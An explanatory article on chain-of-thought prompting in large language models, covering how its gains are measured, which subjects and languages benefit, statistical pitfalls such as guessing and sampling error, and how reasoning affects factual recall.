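# Chain-of-thought prompting across subjects and languages in question answering by large language models

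## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and how is its effect measured?

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a large language model for intermediate steps before its final answer. The model is a program that learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and the prompt is the text a user gives it. The intermediate steps are called the chain of thought (CoT). In direct answering, the prompt asks for the answer at once. Researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and have tested it most heavily on mathematics. It may help less in history or law, where a question can depend on factual recall, which means using facts stored in the model without documents or search. It may also help less in Korean or Swahili than in English. To find out, researchers have to compare improvements between subjects or languages, which is harder than measuring a single improvement.

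### Why written steps can change the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

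p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

When a model writes out its working before answering, the answer depends on that working as well as the question, whereas an answer given as the first token depends on the question alone. For example, a model that has already written "6 tennis balls" only has to add 6 to the 5 in the question.

In theory, written steps should matter because nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) argues that without written steps, this depth limits how many computations the model can do one after another, and that writing T steps raises the limit to T. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the added power depends heavily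 on the length of the chain. These results concern what a transformer can compute in principle, and a trained model may fall well short of them.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in English that take two to eight steps each. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved 5.2% of the test problems when trained to give only the final answer, and 20.6% when it wrote out solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that the written tokens store intermediate values much as variables do in a program, though the evidence comes from two artificial tasks and one small model.

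Extra tokens might help simply by giving the model more computation. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having models write a row of dots instead of the steps. On GSM8K, the dots did about as well as direct answering. A prompt that put the steps after the answer also did about as well, which is evidence against the idea that the steps only help the model recall relevant knowledge. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that models with suitable training can benefit from meaningless filler on some problems whose parts they can work out in parallel.

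### One problem in four formats

When a question is in a language other than English, the model can write its steps in that language or in English. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators translated into ten languages. In its sample problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The German version begins "Roger hat 5 Tennisbälle" and ends "Wie viele Tennisbälle hat er jetzt?" ("How many tennis balls does he have now?").

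| Format | Question the model receives | Reply, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | German | Antwort: 11 |
| Native-language steps | German | Roger begann mit 5 Bällen. … 5 + 6 = 11. Die Antwort ist 11. |
| English steps | German | Roger started with 5 balls. … 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| Translate-then-solve | English translation | Roger started with 5 balls. … 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |

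The arithmetic is the same in every format, but the language skills required differ. With native-language steps, the model must understand the German question and reason in German. With English steps, it must still understand the German question but can reason in English. In translate-then-solve, Google Translate translates the question first, so the model receives only the translation, including any errors.

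### Where the method came from

The tennis-ball problem first appeared in English, in a paper by Wei and colleagues. They used few-shot prompts, which place a few solved examples, called exemplars, before the question. A "5-shot" prompt has five. Earlier few-shot prompts had paired each example question with only an answer. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars that also showed the working, and the models imitated the pattern. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest models they tested.

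Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the solved examples were not essential. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps instructions, but no solved examples. They added "Let's think step by step" and let the model write out its steps. They then fed the question and those steps back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

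Both results concern models that have long since been replaced. Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters, but smaller models now benefit too. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models of at most 35 billion parameters, and the one-third that benefited most gained about 69 points on GSM8K.

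### Asking for steps and training for them

Developers now train some models to reason in steps, usually with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs leading to good results. These reasoning-trained models write a long chain of thought whether or not the user asks for one, so asking adds little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each per prompt. "Think step by step" raised average performance by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Sonnet 3.5, neither of them reasoning-trained. Among the reasoning-trained models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Because these models reason under both prompts, the small differences don't show whether reasoning in steps helps them.

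Ordinary models can also reason when asked for a direct answer. When Ariel and colleagues asked their 29 models for only the final answer on GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and most of these contained real reasoning steps. The researchers therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asks for the answer alone. For a forced answer, the evaluator writes the opening of the reply and cuts the model off after a few words. On competition mathematics, CoT raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones.

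The requested answer shows what a user would get, while the forced answer removes written reasoning but may disturb the model in other ways, so neither figure is definitive. Choosing between them is hard to avoid with the newest systems, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

### The CoT gain and two comparisons

The CoT gain is accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting minus accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points. It can be negative. Two further quantities build on it:

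- the difference between subjects: the gain in one subject minus the gain in another, in the same language;
- the difference between languages: the gain in English minus the gain in another language, in the same subject.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Direct answering | With CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, English | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| History, English | 70% | 72% | +2 |
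| Mathematics, Swahili | 25% | 45% | +20 |
| History, Swahili | 50% | 51% | +1 |

In English, reasoning steps add 30 points to accuracy in mathematics and 2 in history, a difference of 28 points. In Swahili, they add 20 points in mathematics and 1 in history, a smaller difference of 19 points but in the same direction. The gain in mathematics is therefore 10 points larger in English than in Swahili. These differences can't be inferred from accuracy alone, since the model is more accurate in history than in mathematics but gains far less from the steps there.

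Models that reason without being asked can distort comparisons between subjects and between languages. If a model works through mathematics problems even when the prompt asks only for the answer, but answers history questions in a word, the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting in mathematics will be too small, and so will the difference between subjects. The same would happen between languages if the model reasoned without being asked more often in English than in Swahili.

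### Guessing and ceilings

Many comparisons between subjects use MMLU, a multiple-choice test in English. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected questions in 57 subjects and sorted them into humanities, social science, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other", which includes medicine and business. Each question has four options, and they took the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. When a model writes a chain of thought first, a program usually has to find the chosen letter in the text, and it can miss the letter if the format is unexpected.

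With four options, blind guessing scores 25%. A score of 50% is then better than chance, whereas *FactoryBench* (2026) points out that the same score shows nothing where guessing alone earns 50%. Guessing also compresses gains. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. It scores 40 + 60/4 = 55%. If steps let it work out 60%, it scores 70%. The improvement is 20 points in what the model can solve but only 15 in its score, while on GSM8K, where the model must write a number, the full 20 would show. *MuseBench* (2026) uses a standard correction for K options:

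adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The correction for guessing rescales scores so that guessing averages 0 and a perfect score is 1. With four options, it multiplies every gain by 4/3, so the hypothetical 2-point gain in English history would become 2.7 points. The correction assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, but models may favor some letters.

A model that already answers 95% of questions correctly cannot gain more than 5 points, however useful the steps are. A model that barely understands the language may gain nothing, because steps cannot help if it has misread the question. Even between these extremes, equal gains in points need not mean that the steps helped equally. If steps always multiplied the odds of a correct answer by four, accuracy would rise from 5% to about 17%, from 50% to 80%, and from 90% to about 97%. These are gains of about 12,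 30 and 7 points from the same effect on the odds.

Psychologists know this problem from memory experiments. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) describe an example in which a longer delay lowers recall by 0.16 after thorough study and by 0.30 after light study, even though underlying memory strength falls equally in both cases. The larger drop in recall after light study therefore does not show a larger loss of memory. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that, for probabilities in general, two influences that add up on one scale can seem to depend on each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

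One remedy is to check whether a result also holds on another scale. In the invented table, steps multiply the odds of a correct answer in mathematics by 3.5 in English and by about 2.5 in Swahili, so the effect is larger in English on both scales. A reversal is safer still, because if steps raise accuracy in mathematics and lower it in history, stretching the scale cannot make both effects positive.

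### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and another set would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for questions marked right or wrong. With accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At 50% accuracy this gives:

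| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the minimum for an MMLU subject | 5.0 points | about ±10 points |
| 250, one language of MGSM | 3.2 points | about ±6 points |
| 1,319, the GSM8K test set | 1.4 points | about ±3 points |

The formula is least reliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets all 100 questions right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain to answer the next question correctly.

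*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this error, which only more questions can reduce, from the error that arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the second kind.

A CoT gain has one advantage over a comparison of unrelated scores, because researchers can use the same questions for both prompts. Wang's illustration is a pair of exams. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's paper may simply have been easier. If both sat the same paper, that explanation disappears. In a paired comparison the researcher subtracts the two results question by question and averages the differences. Questions that are hard under both prompts largely cancel out, and the standard error falls:

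SE(gain) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two accuracies, and r is the correlation between the two sets of results. For example, if a model answers 250 questions and gets 50% right with direct answering and 60% with CoT, the 10-point gain has an interval of about ±9 points when the two scores are treated as unrelated. Pairing the results by question narrows the interval to about ±6 points if their correlation is 0.5.

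The difference between two subjects' gains is noisier than either gain, because it contains the error of both and questions from different subjects, such as mathematics and history, cannot be paired. For two MMLU subjects of 100 questions each, with accuracy near 50% and the same correlation of 0.5, the interval is about ±10 points for each gain and about ±14 points for the difference between them. A difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance, so researchers often pool subjects into groups.

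Researchers can pair results across languages when the test consists of translations. For each of MGSM's 250 problems, they can subtract the gain in Swahili from the gain in English, then average the differences. However, translations of the same problem are not independent evidence, because a problem that is hard in German is likely to be hard in Thai as well. Miller therefore treats MGSM's 2,500 translated questions as 250 clusters. On results from Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error of the overall score from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

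## Which subjects gain from step-by-step prompting in English?

In English, chain-of-thought prompting helps most with mathematics and formal logic and adds little in most other subjects. The most thorough evidence comes from *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which predates the spread of reasoning-trained models. It combined results from other papers with new tests of 14 ordinary models.

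The main distinction is between symbolic and non-symbolic questions. A symbolic question, like "12 × 4", translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or logic. The question of where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is non-symbolic, because there is no standard way to turn rivers and cups into formulas. Some questions fall in between. MuSR, a test built on long stories, includes murder mysteries in which the murderer is the suspect with motive, means and opportunity. That rule is formal, but finding the three elements in the story takes common sense.

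### What 110 papers reported

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found 110 papers with a total of 1,218 comparisons between CoT and direct answering on the same model and test. When a paper tried several prompts, they used the best score for each method. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without regard to the results.

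With CoT, accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other categories, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. The researchers don't count that difference as a success for CoT, because writing out steps uses more computation. Direct answering might improve as much with the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

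A survey like this depends on which tests and prompts other researchers chose. The paper's own experiments removed much of that variation by testing all 14 models on the same 20 datasets.

### Fourteen models on the same tests

The results below are for zero-shot prompts, averaged over the models. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how much CoT multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

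| Category | Examples | Direct answering | With CoT | CoT gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 | 3.45 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 | 1.55 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 | 1.25 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law-school admission questions | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 | 1.09 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 | 1.05 |

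"Soft reasoning" means drawing more than simple inferences from ordinary language. The categories rank in the same order whether their gains are measured in points or in odds, so the high starting scores in knowledge and commonsense don't explain the ranking.

Average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 84.4% on GSM8K and from 21.7% to 49.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The largest gains for any one model were 67.2 points on GSM8K and 45.3 on MATH. But the average fell by 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and by 0.4 on reading comprehension questions from the law-school test.

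Unrequested reasoning in the direct answers probably had little effect on these gains. Sprague and colleagues found that, under the direct prompts, the answer began on average within the first 70 characters of the reply for every model and test.

The researchers also checked whether the small gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks could be due to chance. They used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of questions from the test, keeps each question's two results together, and counts how often the gain disappears. With 13 datasets and 14 models, there were 182 comparisons, so about nine would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if steps made no difference. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/182 ≈ 0.00027.

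Fifty-nine comparisons passed the threshold, including 26 of the 28 on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, ten on StrategyQA and six on MuSR. A threshold this strict can easily miss a real gain of a point or two, so the comparisons that failed don't prove that step-by-step prompting had no effect.

### MMLU and the equals sign

MMLU looks like an exception, since most of its questions test knowledge. CoT added 3.2 points there on average, and 10.3 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. For two Llama models, Sprague and colleagues listed the three subjects that improved most on each test:

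| Model | MMLU subject | Direct → CoT | MMLU-Pro subject | Direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Elementary mathematics | 46.8 → 88.4 | Mathematics | 23.6 → 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | High-school mathematics | 39.6 → 71.5 | Business | 29.4 → 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Miscellaneous | 83.9 → 89.9 | Physics | 27.9 → 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Elementary mathematics | 82.3 → 94.7 | Mathematics | 44.5 → 68.3 |
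| Llama 3.1 70B | Medical genetics | 93.0 → 97.0 | Business | 44.0 → 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | High-school mathematics | 61.5 → 82.2 | Chemistry | 40.5 → 64.0 |

Business is on the list because many of its questions involve calculations with money. Medical genetics is there because the ranking uses the share of errors removed. Its rise from 93% to 97% on 100 questions removed four of seven errors, which could easily be luck, but this places it above high-school mathematics, which gained 20.7 points.

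Subject names are therefore a rough guide to which questions involve calculation. The researchers looked instead for a feature of individual questions, and the best they found was an equals sign. They divided the questions by whether "=" appeared in either the question's text or the model's CoT response. They report that up to 95% of the MMLU gain came from the group with an equals sign.

That figure is near the top of the range across models, which runs from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU-Pro the median share is higher, at about 89%, and the range is 51% to 98%.

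Each group's share of the gain also depends on how many questions it contains. With GPT-4o, only 10.3% of the MMLU questions fell into the equals-sign group, but they contributed 2.4 points of the total gain of 4.2. All the other questions contributed 1.8 points. Accuracy therefore rose by about 23 points in the equals-sign group and about 2 points in the rest, a much sharper contrast than one would expect from the group's 58% share of the gain.

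A weakness of the test is that the model writes its response after receiving the CoT prompt, so the prompt affects both the accuracy and the grouping. Suppose a model faces 100 physics questions. On 60 it recalls the right formula and writes an equation, and the CoT prompt raises its accuracy on these from 40% to 90%. On the other 40 it recalls no formula, writes a paragraph of prose and scores 30% with or without the CoT prompt. The equals-sign group gains 50 points and the other group gains nothing. Although all 100 questions call for a calculation, the equals sign has partly sorted them by whether the model could solve them.

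The equals-sign group also contains different questions for different models. The test is good evidence that the gains occur where models write equations, but weaker evidence about which questions would gain, because many questions can be sorted only after the model has written its steps. Sorting by the question alone, or by a reference solution, would avoid this problem.

### Why calculation gains

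Solving a word problem has two stages. Planning turns the text into a calculation, such as 5 + 2 × 3 for Roger's tennis balls. Execution works out the result. Written steps could help with either stage, so Sprague and colleagues separated the two. They used few-shot prompts to have models write a plan as a short Python program, then tried three ways of getting the answer from it. The model gave the answer immediately after the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or an external solver, here the Python interpreter, ran the plan.

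| Method | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K-Hard, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20.1% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 19.6% | 39.3% | 5.5% | 17.4% |
| Plan, then CoT | 78.7% | 92.0% | 32.4% | 51.5% |
| CoT alone | 86.4% | 94.2% | 32.4% | 52.2% |
| Plan, then external solver | 80.3% | 90.5% | 57.9% | 70.4% |

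A plan alone barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 19.6% when it had to answer straight after writing one. When Python executed plans that the model wrote in the same way, the score was 80.3%. Most of the plans must therefore have been sound, but the model could not carry them out without written steps.

On GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers, the external solver beat CoT by 18 to 26 points because long arithmetic is difficult for a language model even with steps. The solver also did well on some logic tests, such as the simpler deductive problems of ContextHub, where GPT-4o mini scored 90.7% with the solver and 59.2% with CoT. On FOLIO, another logic test, the model scored 62.6% with the solver and 70.4% with CoT. A quarter of its FOLIO plans had errors that kept the solver from running them, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses.

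The researchers conclude that CoT is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. This would also explain why CoT helps so little on commonsense questions, which require almost no calculation. In mathematics, though, the experiment covers only grade-school problems, whose solutions are easy to plan. Planning may account for more of the gain in competition mathematics.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested a related idea by sorting GSM8K problems by the number of calculation steps they require. Unlike the equals-sign test, this sorts a problem the same way whichever prompt the model receives. The results for Qwen-2.5-32B were:

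| Calculation steps | Problems | Direct answering | With CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

As calculations grew longer, accuracy fell sharply without written steps but hardly changed with them. The last row has only 14 problems, but the drop between two or three steps and four to six is based on hundreds. On MATH, where Kurtulush estimated calculation length by counting equations, the same model's direct accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4%, while its CoT accuracy stayed between 82% and 89%.

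Memorized answers probably don't explain the gain. Kurtulush repeated the experiment on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers, and all three models he tested still gained 60 to 65 points.

### What counts as science

Whether science gains depends on which questions are classed as science. The survey of 110 papers classed physics problems as mathematics. In their experiments, Sprague and colleagues classed ARC, a school science test, as knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as mathematics.

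Step-by-step prompting produced no gain on GPQA. The 14 models averaged about 24% with either prompt, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and we can't tell from scores that low whether steps help. Without GPQA, the average gain in the mathematics category would be about 37 points instead of 27.6. Meincke and colleagues also took their science questions from GPQA, and they found that steps helped Sonnet 3.5, a model that both studies tested, though perhaps in different versions. The lack of gain is therefore poor evidence that graduate-level science doesn't benefit.

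On the harder part of ARC, the average gain from CoT was 2.5 points, some of which may come from how replies were scored. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2 7B gained the most (10.7 and 8.6 points). They also had the highest share of direct replies in which the scoring program could not find an answer (10.0% and 10.7%), but it found one in nearly all of their CoT replies. If the unreadable direct replies were counted as wrong, they could account for most or all of both gains.

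A more useful comparison separates the sciences. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) reports GPT-4o mini's results on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with direct answering and with a reflection method at two depths. The method isn't plain CoT, but it too has the model reason before it answers. At the greater depth, the results included:

| Subject | Questions | Direct answering | With reflection | Change |
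|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 324 | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Chemistry | 282 | 24.5% | 33.7% | +9.2 |
| Biology | 179 | 77.1% | 76.5% | −0.6 |
| Law | 275 | 34.5% | 28.0% | −6.5 |
| History | 95 | 56.8% | 48.4% | −8.4 |

Of these changes, only the gains in physics and chemistry remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Biology scores did not improve, although they were 23 points below the maximum, probably because biology questions more often ask for a definition or a fact, while physics and chemistry questions often need a calculation. An average gain for "science" would depend mainly on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

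Biology sometimes benefits from step-by-step reasoning when the humanities do not. In *When to Think and When to Look* (2025), which tested models on questions with images, the reasoning version of a small model did better in biology, physics, chemistry and mathematics, but showed no consistent improvement in literature, history and art. Interpreting an image may require inferences that recalling a definition does not, and a small model may need steps to answer questions that a larger one answers correctly at once.

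### Exceptions and the risk of circularity

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions with hidden steps, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the invention of the laptop. The dataset's makers designed it to reward this kind of decomposition. CoT added 4.3 points on average, but three models did slightly worse with it, including GPT-4o, which fell from 85.5% to 84.5%. Sprague and colleagues attribute the modest gain to each step being easy once the model has identified it.

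Results on MuSR were mixed. CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the murder mysteries from 70.8% to 87.6%, but ten of the 14 models did worse with CoT on the part that asks for the best way to assign people to tasks. Worked examples improved the scores of several of these models. Both parts have an underlying formal structure, so such a structure does not guarantee that CoT will help.

Step-by-step prompting helps on MMLU's moral scenarios, which seems surprising. Each question describes two situations and asks whether the narrator acted wrongly in each, so every answer option combines two verdicts. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the steps help because combining the verdicts is a symbolic operation. This is plausible, but their approach risks making the claim that CoT helps symbolic tasks hard to refute, because researchers who look for symbolic elements only after a task has shown a gain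 will usually find some.

Two points count against that worry. The survey's categories came from task descriptions, not results, and some tasks with several steps don't gain. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from different passages, and accuracy on them fell by 1.2 points on average. On HotpotQA, a similar test, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points in much newer models. Having several steps is evidently not enough to produce a gain if each step is easy.

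Answer format could also explain why mathematics gains more than other subjects. Mathematics tests often ask for a number, while most other tests are multiple-choice, where lucky guesses shrink the measured gain. But correcting for guessing changes the gains too little to remove the difference, and there was still no gain on MuSiQue, which isn't multiple-choice either.

### Later studies

Kurtulush publicly registered his hypotheses before completing the experiment, which tested three models from 2024. He cut direct answers short, which left no room for unrequested reasoning. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 60.6 points on GSM8K, 60.5 on MATH, 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on the harder part of ARC. He had predicted that it would have no effect on MMLU scores or lower them, but all three models improved slightly. He took each test's questions in order and stopped at 800, so if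 the MMLU questions were grouped by subject, his sample covers only some of that test's 57 subjects.

Researchers often test newer models with a built-in reasoning mode switched on and off. The difference in scores reflects the model's training as well as the written steps, so it isn't directly comparable with gains from a prompt. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B this way on 20 groups of questions, many from teachers' exams. Mathematics questions from Praxis, an American licensing exam for teachers, gained 26.1 points. Scores improved in 18 of the 20 groups, a much broader benefit than Sprague and colleagues found. The other two groups tested judgment about teaching rather than knowledge of a subject.

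The benefit largely disappears on simple questions. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models and found that reasoning models often wrote hundreds of extra tokens on the simplest queries without becoming more accurate. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes that benchmark as showing that arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and algorithms generally benefit from reasoning, while simple factual and general-knowledge questions often don't.

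Gains in commonsense have stayed small on average, but they can vary widely by type of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning added 3.3 points overall for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude gained 33.3 points on questions about what a speaker really means, while reasoning lowered scores in several other categories. Results are also mixed on tests of inferring what other people think. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models scored higher than their ordinary counterparts on one such test but lower in every pairing on another.

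Some of the largest losses from CoT are in law, but the answer format may be the cause. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) found that on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court decisions, CoT significantly lowered the accuracy of seven of nine models, by 8.8 to 37.2 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2 points on the same questions. The study suggests that the other models failed to follow the required format while writing their steps. On a test about contracts, one model gained 43.8 points with CoT, largely because its direct answers had been unreadable. Both results are therefore weak evidence on whether writing out steps improves legal reasoning.

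Factual recall departs most clearly from the older pattern. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1% with minimal reasoning to 41.4% with reasoning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025).

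## Does reasoning before answering help a model recall facts?

Models trained to reason recall facts better when they reason first, even if the question has only one step. This is puzzling because such a question can't be broken down. For example, with its reasoning mode off, Gemini 2.5 Flash said that Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, but with the mode on, it gave the correct year, 2018. By contrast, Sprague and colleagues found that prompting models to reason helped little outside mathematics and logic.

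### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Switching reasoning on or off does not change the facts stored in a model. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two English tests, without web search: SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

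They measured recall with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to the same question is correct. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right twice. One answer picked at random has a 20% chance of being right, so pass@1 is 20%. Five answers picked from the ten include a right one 78% of the time, so pass@5 is 78%. With n answers, of which c are right, the formula is:

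pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k are wrong, which is 56/252 in the example.

Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A high pass@100 is less useful in practice, because a user who saw all 100 answers would not know which to believe. As k rises, the scores with and without reasoning should converge if reasoning only makes fairly likely answers more frequent, but the difference should persist if reasoning brings out answers that the model almost never gives otherwise.

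Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The difference persisted, and often grew, up to 100 samples. Weaker models had larger relative gains, partly because they started from lower scores.

Multi-step questions mixed in with the simple ones probably don't explain the result. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified's questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the complex ones, though there were too few of those to rule out a moderate difference.

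### Filler text as extra computation

Writing anything at all before the answer gives the model more computation. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational-buffer effect. To test it, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy for single answers was:

| Test | Reasoning off | Filler | Reasoning on |
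|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The last column comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second, so it is not exactly comparable. Even so, filler appears to account for most of the gain in single answers. When the researchers combined results for up to 100 samples, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning.

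To test whether the model simply works better in its reasoning mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of that mode in training, the researchers kept the mode on but inserted "Let me think." only once. The model consistently did better when the phrase was repeated, so the length must have mattered. On the Pennington question, it gave the correct year, 2018, with the repeated phrase and a wrong year with the single one.

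The benefit has a limit. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

These results contrast with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that models did no better with rows of dots than when answering directly. Training to reason may have taught newer models to use such tokens. However, Wei and colleagues tested much older models on mathematics, so training is only one of several differences between the studies.

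### Related facts as a route to the answer

On simple factual questions, a model's written reasoning rarely contains deductions. Gekhman and colleagues found that the model tends to list candidate answers, recall related facts or plan a search it can't carry out. They proposed that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming.

With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off, and it again named Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

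They repeated this on both full tests, using another language model to extract the facts and remove any that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the tested model's answer. The remaining facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning and worked clearly better than meaningless text. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with these facts, with the mode left on, worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

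The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer in another context, and these mentions could have served as hints. When a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, the remaining facts helped less, but still much more than meaningless text. The content of the reasoning therefore matters as well as its length, at least in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in the filler and priming experiments. The facts may help in different ways. A list of the first nine kings of Nepal, for example, brings the topic to mind and also turns the question into a request for the next name in the list.

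### When reasoning makes recall worse

A model may state false facts while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning outputs per question and used a model with web search to check the facts in them. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

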